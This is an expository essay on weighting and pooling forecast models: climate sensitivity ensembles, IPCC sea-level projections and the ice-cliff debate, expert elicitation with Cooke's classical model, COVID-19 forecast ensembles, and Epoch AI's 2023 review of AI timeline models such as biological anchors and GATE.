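Suppose models A and B are near copies and both run hot, while C is unrelated to them and fits the past somewhat better. A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 0.6 times σ_D from observations, respectively. A and B are 0.2 times σ_S apart, and each is 2 times σ_S from C. For A, the top of the fraction is exp(−1) = 0.37 and the bottom is 1 + 0.96 + 0.02 = 1.98, which gives 0.19. The same calculation gives 0.27 for B and 0.67 for C. Dividing each result by the sum of all three makes the weights add up to 100%.

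| | Projected warming | Equal weights | Accuracy only | Independence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0°C | 33% | 23% | 26% | 17% |
| Model B | 4.8°C | 33% | 33% | 26% | 24% |
| Model C | 3.4°C | 33% | 44% | 49% | 60% |
| Weighted average | | 4.4°C | 4.2°C | 4.2°C | 4.0°C |

Half of the reduction here comes from counting A and B as little more than one model, not from how well the models fit observations.

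Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues applied the method to 33 CMIP6 models in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (2020). They judged each model's accuracy by how well it reproduced the recent warming trend and the patterns and variability of temperature and air pressure. They measured similarity by comparing the models' maps of average temperature and pressure, and the resulting groups matched the known relationships between models.

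The weighted projections couldn't be scored against the real future, so they were tested against older models instead. One CMIP5 model at a time stood in for the real world. The CMIP6 models were weighted by how well they matched its simulated past, and the weighted projections were then compared with its simulated future. Weighting improved the projections by about 17% on average. This test shows that the method works if the real climate behaves like one of the models, but it can't detect an error that all the models share.

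The next table gives results for 2081–2100 compared with 1995–2014 under SSP5-8.5, a very high emissions scenario. The group that designs CMIP's scenarios now considers emissions that high implausible, but the scenario is still useful for comparing methods.

| | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP6 models, equal weights | 4.1°C | |
| Brunner and colleagues' weights | 3.7°C | 3.1 to 4.6°C (66% range) |
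| IPCC assessment, 2021 | 3.5°C | 2.4 to 4.8°C (90% range) |

The weighted models and the IPCC both gave estimates below the raw average, but these estimates don't independently confirm each other because both rely on the observed warming of recent decades.

### How much a good fit to the past proves

Climate modelers know how much the Earth has warmed when they adjust uncertain parameters to make a model behave acceptably. A model may therefore match the observed warming because its developers tuned it, and giving it more weight for that match would then count the same evidence twice. Weighting AI timeline models by how well they match METR's past measurements has the same problem if their builders fit them to those measurements.

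A model can also match past warming for the wrong reasons. Aerosols, tiny particles from burning fuel, cool the planet. Boardman and colleagues point out that a model with high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling can produce the same past temperatures as one with low sensitivity and weak cooling, but their temperatures will diverge as the air gets cleaner. In their list, the French model CNRM-CM6-1-HR has a TCR of 2.48°C and the Chinese model FGOALS-g3 has a TCR of only 1.54°C, yet FGOALS-g3 warms slightly more in their measure of change since 1975, by 0.91°C compared with 0.84°C.

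Henn and colleagues found a similar gap between fit and extrapolation when they compared eight AI-based climate models, all trained on the same data for 1979 to 2014. The models simulated the historical climate about as well as a conventional model, although some underestimated the warming trend. When the researchers raised sea-surface temperatures by 2 or 4°C, beyond anything in the training data, the models' predictions diverged.

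The result also depends heavily on which observations a researcher uses. Two studies from 2026 estimated TCR with emergent constraints. This method finds a relationship across many models between something measurable today and future warming, then uses the real measurement to estimate actual future warming. Boardman and colleagues used surface warming up to 2024. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) used both surface warming and satellite measurements of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it sends back to space.

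| Study | Observations | Best estimate of TCR | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boardman and colleagues | Surface warming between 1975–1985 and 2014–2024 | 1.8°C | 1.3 to 2.3°C |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | Surface warming trend, 1981–2024 | 1.7°C | 1.2 to 2.2°C |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | Trends in absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat, 2001–2024 | 2.4°C | 1.8 to 3.0°C |

The two estimates from surface temperature agree closely, and both would rule out the hottest models, but the satellite data favor models in the upper half of the range. No model matched both the surface trend and the satellite trends within the uncertainty, so which models get the most weight would depend on whether the weighting scheme used surface or satellite data.

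Gyuleva and colleagues argue that natural fluctuations, such as the cool eastern Pacific, held down surface warming for much of the period. They estimate that earlier studies that stopped in 2014 underestimated TCR by about 0.3°C. After filtering out these fluctuations and using only the years since 2001, they get 2.0°C from surface temperature, much closer to the satellite figure. Their revised range is 1.9 to 2.6°C, and they conclude that it is getting harder to exclude the high-sensitivity models entirely. They gave each model family equal weight, but this correction made little difference.

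Their range is narrower than either the surface or the satellite range in the table, and appears to be roughly where the estimates for recent years overlap. An overlap shrinks as two tests disagree more, so its width is a poor measure of uncertainty. If the conflict means that one of the tests is misleading, a linear pool of the two would be safer, and much wider. The researchers caution in a conference summary that estimates from short recent trends are much more uncertain. Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, reports that the climate scientist Drew Shindell welcomed the filtering but was not yet convinced that the satellite trends are a good yardstick. The article's claim that the discarded models "were right" goes well beyond the evidence.

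Relationships found in one generation of models may also fail in the next. *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5: do they hold for CMIP6?* (2020) tested 11 published constraints on ECS, most of them based on CMIP5. Nearly all were weaker in the new models, and the resulting ranges were 51% wider on average. Changes in how the models represent clouds probably explain much of this, but some of the original relationships may have been coincidences. With only a few dozen related models and thousands of measurable features of the climate, researchers can easily find meaningless correlations. There are far fewer AI timeline models, so a rule that weights them by some aspect of their fit to past data would be even easier to get wrong.

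### The same problem in economic scenarios

CMIP takes its emissions scenarios from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land use. The IPCC collects these models' scenarios in a database. The database is an ensemble of opportunity in which one model can appear dozens of times, but readers often treat it as a sample of possible futures, for instance by quoting the median year in which its scenarios reach net-zero emissions.

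*Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (Fujimori, Krey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 937 of the 1,336 scenarios submitted for the IPCC's latest assessment (70%) came from intercomparison projects. Most of these projects were European, and the four main ones since 2017 had only six to nine models each. A team generally had to belong to the funded consortium to take part, which made it hard for modelers in countries such as China, India and Brazil to contribute on the same scale.

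Suppose one model supplies 60 scenarios that reach net zero around 2050, and four others supply ten each that reach it around 2070. The median scenario reaches net zero around 2050, even though four of the five models put the date around 2070. Giving each model equal weight would move the median to 2070, but the result would still summarize the models that happened to be included rather than give a probability.

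Fujimori and colleagues propose an open platform for comparing integrated assessment models, patterned on CMIP. Any team could join, and organizers would publish each set of experiments for comment before anyone ran it. The platform would check whether submissions are consistent with historical statistics, whether they are feasible in the next few years (a country can't quickly finish nuclear plants that it hasn't planned), and whether their totals add up. They expect money, staff, and large differences in model quality to be obstacles. They also acknowledge that integrated assessment models are less alike than climate models, which makes common experiments harder to design. AI timeline models have the same problem, since some simulate an economy or a research process and others only extend a trend.

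## Sea-level rise: what the IPCC did with processes few models could represent

Climate models differ in how their clouds and oceans respond to warming, but nearly all of them simulate both. Sea-level rise is harder to project because much of the risk of a very large rise this century comes from the West Antarctic Ice Sheet and depends partly on a mechanism that most ice-sheet models leave out and glaciologists dispute. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC considered this mechanism separately from its main projections.

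### How an ice cliff might collapse

West Antarctica's ice lies in a bowl of rock far below sea level and holds enough water to raise the oceans by about 5 meters, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Soon Will the Seas Rise?* (2025). Its glaciers flow out over the sea, where they form floating ice shelves hundreds of meters thick. The shelves catch on underwater ridges and hold back the glaciers behind them. In 2002 meltwater forced open cracks in the Larsen B shelf, which broke up in little more than a month. The glaciers behind it then flowed up to eight times faster, and the front of one, Crane Glacier, collapsed repeatedly.

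If a much thicker glacier lost its shelf, a tall cliff of ice would stand in the sea. Above a certain height, such a cliff breaks under its own weight. Because the rock in West Antarctica slopes downward inland, each collapse could expose thicker ice and a taller cliff, and the retreat would keep itself going. Glaciologists call this hypothesis marine ice-cliff instability. Marine ice-sheet instability is a different process that doesn't require collapsing cliffs. In that process, the line where a glacier begins to float moves down the slope, and thicker ice flows out faster.

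Robert DeConto and David Pollard brought the ice-cliff hypothesis to wide attention with a 2016 study in *Nature*. In DeConto and Pollard's model, as Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability …*, cliffs start to fail at 80 meters above the water, and above 100 meters they retreat by 10 meters a day. DeConto and Pollard based this rule on limited observations of Crane Glacier and a glacier in Greenland. With high emissions, their model projected that Antarctica alone would add about 1 meter to sea level by 2100 and more than 15 meters by 2300. In 2021 they and their colleagues cut these estimates to about 0.35 and 9 meters, although the model still included the mechanism.

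Most modelers leave the mechanism out because nobody has directly observed a self-sustaining collapse. When the IPCC wrote its 2021 report, all the projections that included the mechanism came from this one model.

### From a caveat to a storyline

The IPCC had already tried several ways of handling rapid ice loss, as *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) recounts. In its first three reports, the IPCC left rapid ice loss out of the projection tables and called a large contribution this century unlikely. In 2007 it declined to say how likely such a contribution was. In 2013 it gave a "likely" range for total sea-level rise, with the caveat that a collapse in Antarctica could contribute several tenths of a meter more.

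Kopp and colleagues, who include authors of the IPCC's sea-level chapters, examined five regional assessments that used the 2013 figures without an IPCC author's help. Four treated the likely range as having a 90% probability, although the IPCC had meant about two in three. Only one cited the caveat as a reason to consider a higher rise.

For the 2021 report, the IPCC therefore put the disputed processes into the main charts and tables. It produced four probability distributions that differed mainly in their treatment of the ice sheets. Two came from comparisons of many ice-sheet models. The third used the revised ice-cliff model, and the fourth used the judgments of an expert panel. The IPCC based its likely ranges only on the first two, because it had at least medium confidence in the processes those models included. The likely rise by 2100, relative to 1995–2014, was 0.3 to 0.6 meters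 with low emissions and 0.6 to 1.0 meters with very high emissions.

The IPCC showed the wider ranges from all four distributions separately, in lighter shading. Its summary for policymakers also included a dashed line for a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", which reaches 1.6 meters in 2100. The storyline describes how a series of physical events could unfold, in which ice shelves break up early, both kinds of instability spread around Antarctica, and Greenland loses ice faster than projected. RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* quotes the IPCC as saying it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters by 2100 and 5 meters by 2150 with very high emissions.

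For 2300, the ice-cliff model gave a rise of 9.5 to 16.2 meters and the other methods gave 1.7 to 6.3 meters. A quantile average of the two ranges could fall largely in the gap between them.

The term "low-likelihood" in the storyline's name could easily lead readers to conclude that scientists had found the probability to be low. The IPCC also uses the term for outcomes whose probability is not well known, which is what it meant here. The underlying studies also allowed low-confidence projections for only two emissions scenarios, and current policies lead to emissions between the two.

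### Bounds or a single distribution

The IPCC combined its distributions with a probability box, or p-box, which gives the bounds of a set of distributions without choosing among them. If Qᵢ(θ) is again the value below which distribution i puts a share θ of its probability, the edges of the box are:

lower edge: L(θ) = the smallest of Q₁(θ), Q₂(θ), …, Qₙ(θ)

upper edge: U(θ) = the largest of Q₁(θ), Q₂(θ), …, Qₙ(θ)

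The IPCC's likely range runs from the lowest 17th percentile among the distributions to the highest 83rd percentile. It contains the 17–83% range of every distribution, so each distribution gives it a probability of at least 66%. The IPCC could state that probability without deciding which distribution was best.

The p-box also gives probabilities as ranges. Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* that, with very high emissions, the chance of more than 1 meter of rise by 2100 is between 2% and 51%. A linear pool would average the four distributions' probabilities into one figure, but it would need a weight for each distribution. For the two invented AI timelines in the first section, a p-box would put the chance of arrival before 2035 between 1% and 99%, which represents the disagreement accurately but is of very little use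 to a planner.

Adding a distribution can widen a p-box but never narrow it, so one bad model can set its edge. A p-box therefore depends heavily on which models are included. The IPCC handled this by making two p-boxes, one for medium-confidence projections and one for all four distributions.

Grandey and colleagues point out that some users, such as people planning critical infrastructure, need a 95% quantile, which the IPCC gave only with low confidence. They propose a single blended distribution that follows the average of the two medium-confidence distributions between the 17% and 83% quantiles. Outside that range, the weight shifts steadily toward the edges of the wider box. At the 95% quantile, the wider box's edge of 2.3 meters gets 71% of the weight, and the blended estimate is 1.9 meters.

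| Rise by 2100, very high emissions | Median | 17–83% range | 95% quantile | Chance of more than 1 meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, medium confidence | 0.8 m | 0.6–1.0 m | Not given | Not given |
| IPCC, low confidence | 0.9 m | 0.6–1.6 m | 2.3 m | 2% to 51% |
| Grandey and colleagues' blend | 0.8 m | 0.6–0.9 m | 1.9 m | 16% |

The 16% looks more precise than it is. The blend reaches about 0.9 meters at the 83% quantile and then rises quickly as it starts to include the low-confidence projections, so the chance of passing 1 meter was almost bound to be a little under 17%. If the researchers had started including those projections at a higher quantile, the chance would have been lower. They recommend publishing the p-box or the separate distributions alongside the blend.

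### Asking 22 experts

The IPCC's fourth distribution came from Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. They gathered 22 ice-sheet experts at two workshops in early 2018, in Washington and near London. The experts discussed the questions together but answered them individually.

Each expert gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for three processes: how much snow an ice sheet gains, how much meltwater runs off it, and how much ice it discharges into the sea. They did this for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, at four dates from 2050 to 2300, with warming of either 2°C or 5°C. The organizers specified temperatures instead of emissions so that the answers wouldn't also depend on the experts' views about climate sensitivity.

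The organizers also asked the experts how the processes were linked. For instance, they asked how likely Greenland's runoff was to exceed an expert's 95% quantile if its ice discharge did. The answer would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but a very warm Arctic could raise both. Including these links increased the estimates by roughly 15%.

| Rise from 2000 to 2100 | 2°C of warming | 5°C of warming |
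|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets only, median | 26 cm | 51 cm |
| Ice sheets only, 90% range | 3 to 81 cm | 7 to 178 cm |
| All causes, median | 69 cm | 111 cm |
| All causes, 90% range | 36 to 126 cm | 62 to 238 cm |

The panel was not independent of the IPCC's other three distributions. Its members included DeConto, as well as Sophie Nowicki and Anders Levermann, who led studies behind the medium-confidence projections. Bamber and colleagues think the panel's high estimates probably reflect recent research, including the 2016 ice-cliff study. The experts answered three years before DeConto and his colleagues lowered their projections, so the panel's figures may partly reflect the older, higher ones.

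The panel's estimates probably determined the top of the IPCC's low-confidence range for 2100. With 5°C of warming, the panel's 83rd and 95th percentiles for total sea-level rise were 1.7 and 2.4 meters, close to the IPCC's 1.6 and 2.3 meters.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Bamber and colleagues gave some experts more weight than others, using the classical model, a method developed by Roger Cooke, one of the study's authors. Experts first answer calibration questions whose answers the organizers know or soon will. An earlier ice-sheet panel, for example, had to estimate the yearly ice gain or loss of Iceland's main glaciers. The 2018 panel answered 16 such questions.

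An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bands. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. If sₖ is the share of J answers that fell in band k, and pₖ is the expected share, then:

I = Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ/pₖ)

calibration score = 1 − χ²(2 × J × I)

Here χ² is the cumulative chi-squared distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score, for information, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but it is zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff, which Bamber and colleagues set at 0.01.

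The next table applies the method to three invented experts who each answer 16 questions.

| | True answers in the four bands, lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.8, 7.2, 7.2, 0.8 | | | |
| Expert A | 1, 7, 7, 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Expert B | 2, 6, 5, 3 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 16% |
| Expert C | 4, 3, 4, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but 9 of the 16 answers fell outside them. By design, the weights depend mostly on calibration. In the 2018 panel, calibration scores varied over seven orders of magnitude, while information scores varied by less than a factor of three. Only eight of the 22 experts got any weight, and Bamber and colleagues combined those eight experts' distributions in a weighted linear pool. They warn that averaging quantiles instead "can give a very overconfident result".

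With so few questions, luck has a large effect on the weights. If just one of Expert B's three high misses had fallen inside the 90% range, B's calibration score would have risen from 0.12 to 0.40 and B's weight from 16% to 38%. In the real panel, the combined forecast would have scored best on the 16 questions with a cutoff that left only two experts. Bamber and colleagues kept eight so that both workshops would be represented, and this hardly lowered the score. But the choice can greatly affect the projection. In a trial with nine experts from the earlier panel, giving weight to only two cut the average projected contribution of the ice sheets by 2100 from 62 to 34 centimeters.

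Bamber and colleagues reply that dropping any one question or expert changed the panel's scores very little. They also cite tests on many other panels, in which weighting experts by their answers to some calibration questions improved predictions of the answers to the rest. But those tests can only use questions whose answers are known. An expert who estimates recent glacier measurements well may have no special insight into how an ice sheet will behave in 2100.

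### The classical model applied to COVID-19 forecasts

*A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to models instead of people. It examined forecasts by 22 models from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub of weekly deaths four weeks ahead in 49 states during 2021. By median score across states, 16 of the 22 failed the calibration test at the 5% level, mostly because they were overconfident. The hub's simple baseline had the third-best combined score among the individual models.

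The researchers then compared three ensembles. The combined score in the table is calibration multiplied by information, so higher is better.

| Ensemble | States in which it failed the calibration test | Median combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool with classical-model weights | 0 of 49 | 0.21 |
| Hub's median at each quantile | 12 of 49 | 0.32 |
| Linear pool with equal weights | Almost 75% | 0.01 |

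Colonna and colleagues emphasize the calibration results, which favor the classical model. By the combined score, however, the hub's median did better in a typical state. The comparison also gives the classical model an unfair advantage, because the researchers calculated its weights from the same outcomes they used to score it, about 32 weeks per state. The hub's median used no past scores during nearly all of that period. Ray and colleagues ran a stricter test, applying a different weighting method to new forecasts, and found that it improved forecasts of deaths but not of cases.

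The calibration test assumes that outcomes are independent. Four-week-ahead forecasts made in successive weeks cover overlapping periods and their errors tend to be correlated, so the test probably rejects some models that are reasonably well calibrated.

### What later studies say about ice cliffs

Since the 2021 report, evidence has grown against a rapid ice-cliff collapse this century. Morlighem and colleagues tested the idea on Thwaites Glacier, one of the largest in West Antarctica, using three ice-sheet models. They replaced the 2016 rule with one based on detailed simulations of breaking ice. Under the new rule, cliffs are stable up to 135 meters, and above that height, taller cliffs fail faster.

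In the first experiment, they removed the glacier's entire ice shelf at once. The front stayed close to where it began over the next 100 simulated years. In the second, they forced the glacier to retreat for 50 years into a deeper basin before removing the shelf, which left cliffs taller than 135 meters over large areas. The front retreated slightly for a couple of years, then stopped. Without the shelf, the glacier flowed faster and replaced the ice that broke off. It also stretched and thinned by more than 100 meters a year near the front, which lowered the cliff. The researchers estimate that ice would have to break off 25 times faster to start an unstoppable retreat.

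They made several assumptions that favored collapse, such as ignoring the floating debris that can prop up a cliff. But the new rule probably makes cliffs too stable, because the simulations behind it did not let different kinds of fracture interact continuously.

*The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited* (Sun and Gudmundsson, 2026) avoids that objection by using the original 2016 rule in a high-resolution model. Tall cliffs on fast-flowing glaciers again retreated at first, but the ice soon deformed and lowered them. The rule also predicted retreat in slow-flowing areas where cliffs are already more than 80 meters high, but no such retreat is happening there. The two studies are not fully independent, since Gudmundsson worked on both.

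DeConto still defends the mechanism. He told Quanta Magazine that ice can break off a glacier faster than the glacier's flow replaces it, as happened at Crane Glacier after the Larsen B ice shelf collapsed. However, other evidence for the mechanism has weakened. DeConto and Pollard calibrated their 2016 model to sea levels in past warm periods, and a 2023 study of Australian shorelines about three million years old found that earlier estimates of those levels were probably too high because the land had moved.

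These results make the IPCC's decision look sound. If it had included the ice-cliff model in a linear pool, the main projections would now depend partly on a mechanism that has lost support. Because the IPCC kept the two separate, researchers can revise the low-confidence ranges without changing the likely ones. Planners could also still see the risk. A US government task force used the 2021 report to lower its highest scenario for 2100 from 2.5 to 2.0 meters, but kept a scenario well above the likely range.

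The high figures themselves have held up less well. Only the ice-cliff model produced figures above about 6 meters for 2300. The figures for 2100 have broader support, but they rely heavily on a panel that met in 2018, and a similar panel might give lower figures now. A separate storyline needs updating as much as a main projection does, and so would a storyline about a disputed mechanism for AI catastrophe.

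The case for a high-end storyline doesn't depend only on ice cliffs. Morlighem and colleagues stress that Thwaites could still retreat through marine ice-sheet instability. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reports in *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026) that today's warming may already have committed about 40% of West Antarctica's ice to long-term loss. Much of the remaining dispute is about how many decades or centuries that loss would take.

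## Epoch AI's 2023 review: weighting AI timeline models by judgement

Bamber and colleagues could test their ice-sheet experts on questions with known answers before weighting their forecasts. AI forecasters had no such test in 2023, when the research group Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of advanced AI and combined them into an early ensemble of AI timeline models. Epoch's staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, and Epoch published each person's weights.

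Some of the forecasts were for AGI and others for transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch warned that the definitions differed slightly. Its staff separated five explicit models from five judgments, which came from a survey, forecasting groups and individuals. The people making judgments could use any evidence, including the models, so pooling the two groups separately avoided counting some models twice in one average.

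### Weights without scores

Eight staff members estimated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right. Epoch scaled each person's answers to add up to 100% and averaged them.

| Model | What it does | Arrival by 2050 | Arrival by 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Compares the computation needed with the computation available | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 50% |
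| Semi-informative priors | Treats AI research as a series of failed attempts | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 28% |
| Phase transitions | Extends the history of jumps to faster economic growth | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 16% |
| Insights | Counts the discoveries still needed | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 3% |
| Whole brain emulation | Estimates when computers could simulate a human brain | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 3% |
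| Linear pool | | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |

The pool's figures differ slightly from a direct average of the rows because Epoch first fitted a smooth curve to each forecast's few published points.

All eight people gave most of their weight to the first two models combined. They differed mainly over whether to trust "inside-view" models, which use details of AI development, or "outside-view" models, which use broad historical patterns. On average they preferred the inside view, but they gave brain emulation little weight because current AI progress has little to do with it and its projections of computing power had not come true.

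For the judgments, staff considered how well calibrated each forecaster was likely to be. They gave the highest weights to Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests (40%, median 2043), and to Metaculus (23%, median 2039). Staff disagreed about a survey of AI researchers, which had a response rate of only 17%, and gave it an average weight of 8%. The pooled median of the judgments was 2045, which was 44 years earlier than that of the models.

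Epoch combined the models in a linear pool because they start from different assumptions, and it treated each model's weight as the probability that its assumptions hold. This is correct only if exactly one model's assumptions hold, but all five models could be wrong, or several could be right. Brain emulation is a separate route to advanced AI, so its existence can only bring the arrival date forward. Yet in a linear pool, moving weight from biological anchors to brain emulation would lower the chance of arrival by 2050.

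Epoch combined the judgments by averaging their odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and the pooled odds are the product of the forecasters' odds, each raised to the power of its weight. This gives an 88% chance of arrival by 2100, while a linear pool of the same figures would give 85%. Both rules give 57% for 2050.

A quantile average of the models with Epoch's weights would have put the median after 2100 instead of in 2089. The result also depends heavily on who set the weights. Individual staff members gave biological anchors weights between 14% and 83%. A linear pool gives about a 16% chance of arrival by 2050 with the weights of the person who favored that model least, and 41% with those of the person who favored it most. With the average weights, biological anchors accounts for about four-fifths of the pool's probability before 2050.

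### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra published the biological anchors model in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. It compares the amount of computation, or compute, needed to train a transformative AI with the amount a developer could afford.

Nobody knew how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra used biology as a guide. Her anchors included the computation performed by a human brain over a lifetime and by all animals' brains over the course of evolution. The estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. She weighted the anchors to get a probability distribution for the compute needed with 2020 training methods.

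Her other inputs determine how quickly developers reach that requirement:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute newer methods need to get the same result. The chance of having enough compute by a given year is the share of the distribution of required compute that lies below that year's effective compute.

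If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, then:

years to wait = log(compute needed ÷ compute used in 2020) ÷ log(g)

Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI in 2020, took about 10²³ operations. According to the 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. The table applies the formula to both rates and three possible requirements.

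| Operations needed | Date if compute grows 3.6 times a year | Date if it grows 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³² | 2036 | 2029 |
| 10³⁵ | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |

At the faster rate, even a requirement a thousand times higher delays the date by only about three years.

Most of the error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200% a year. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She assumed efficiency would improve more slowly for transformative AI because researchers couldn't optimize for it directly, but later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other.

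Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models with updated trends now give central dates around 2030. One example is John Crox's 2025 update of a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson's model originally put full automation of the economy around 2040. New growth rates alone moved that date to late 2034, and a lower estimate of the compute required accounted for the rest of the change.

At the end of 2026, the review's model-based median of 2089 looks far too late. Of the current estimates in the first section, only the survey date for full automation of labor is later. The judgment-based median of 2045 looks more plausible. It is a little earlier than the dates from recent expert surveys, but much later than those from Metaculus, METR and the AI Futures Project.

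Epoch's weights reflected doubt about which model was right, but they couldn't correct a bad input inside the model that staff trusted most. If Cotra's biological anchors model had given a 50% chance of arrival by 2030, the same weights would have put the pooled chance at about 27% instead of 8%. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had criticized the model for using single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. Using distributions instead would have given more probability to early dates.

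### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's report on semi-informative priors, also written for Open Philanthropy, makes no assumptions about how AI works. It treats AI research since 1956 as a series of failed trials and estimates the chance that the next one succeeds.

The usual starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n failures. This implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year. If each year counts as a trial, the rule still gives about a 20% chance of success between 2021 and 2036, after 64 failures. Davidson replaced it with a more general rule, which can be written as:

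P(success on the next trial) = 1 / (1/f + n/v)

Here f is the probability of success on the first trial, and v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule sets f to one half and v to 1. Changing f to one in 300 lowers the chance of success by 2036 from 20% to about 4%.

The result depends most on the choice of f and the definition of a trial. Davidson also counted trials by research or compute. Both have been growing, so with these definitions a future year counts as more trials than a past one. Epoch AI reports that his central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. The method's only evidence about results is that AGI hasn't arrived, so nothing AI systems have learned to do since 2020 would raise the estimate unless it counted as AGI.

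### Three later models

Epoch released its own timeline model, the Direct Approach, in May 2023. It also compares the compute needed with the compute available, but it estimates the compute needed from scaling laws, which predict how a language model's error in guessing the next word shrinks as training compute grows. Some of that error is unavoidable, because human writing is not fully predictable. A judge can use the rest to tell the model's text from a person's. When this avoidable error halves, the judge needs about twice as much text to be sure.

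The compute requirement is the amount at which a judge could no longer tell the AI's writing from a person's over a text as long as the task demands, such as a scientific paper. This step influences the result most, and it gives an upper bound because an AI might do the work well without imitating people so closely. With Epoch's default inputs for spending, hardware and algorithms, the median date is 2036. Epoch AI cautions that the model illustrates what happens if trends continue and doesn't represent its authors' overall views.

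Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop to Cotra's. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the research on chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. The inputs include the compute required for full automation, the rate at which AI can replace human researchers, and trends in hardware and training efficiency. The results depend heavily on how much more compute it takes to get from AI that can do 20% of economic tasks to AI that can do all of them. The model projects the course of automation and AI progress, including after full automation. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the feedback loop moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

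*GATE* (2025), also from Epoch, connects compute to the whole economy in three stages:

1. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can do, and how many "digital workers" are available for each.
3. Human and digital workers, together with capital and land, produce output, part of which goes back into AI.

An imaginary planner chooses the investments that maximize the present value of people's consumption.

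The step from compute to the share of tasks automated largely determines the timing. The economic effect then depends on how much the remaining tasks hold back production. If Tᵢ is the amount of task i that workers of both kinds perform, total effective labor is:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), where ρ is negative

A negative ρ means that more of one task can't easily make up for less of another. The next table uses ρ = −1 and assumes unlimited digital workers for every automated task. Effective labor before automation is 1.

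| Share of tasks automated | Effective labor if displaced workers move to other tasks | Effective labor if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 |

GATE's default setting lets workers move freely, which its developers acknowledge could make the economic effects too fast. They also leave out data availability and the creation of new kinds of work. GATE mainly produces a scenario projection of automation, investment and growth, so it would need a probability distribution over its inputs before it could be part of an ensemble of forecasts.

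### Five models, but fewer independent ones

All of these models except semi-informative priors belong to one family. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the family back to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based their predictions on how many operations per second a brain performs. In 1988 Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Cotra's main changes were to estimate the compute needed to train a brain-like system, instead of to run one, and to add algorithmic progress. The Direct Approach, Davidson's 2023 model and GATE all kept her basic comparison.

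The models also share people and data. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Epoch programmed Davidson's model and ran its simulations. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson thanks Cotra, among others, for feedback. The Direct Approach uses Epoch's estimates of spending and algorithmic progress, and Crox used Epoch's data to update Davidson's model.

Semi-informative priors differ in structure from the other four models but are not completely separate from them. Davidson developed both this approach and the 2023 model, and counting trials by compute requires a forecast of compute. If the other four models always made the same errors, all five together would be worth at most two independent models. That is an extreme case, because related models can still give different dates, just as related climate models give different amounts of warming.

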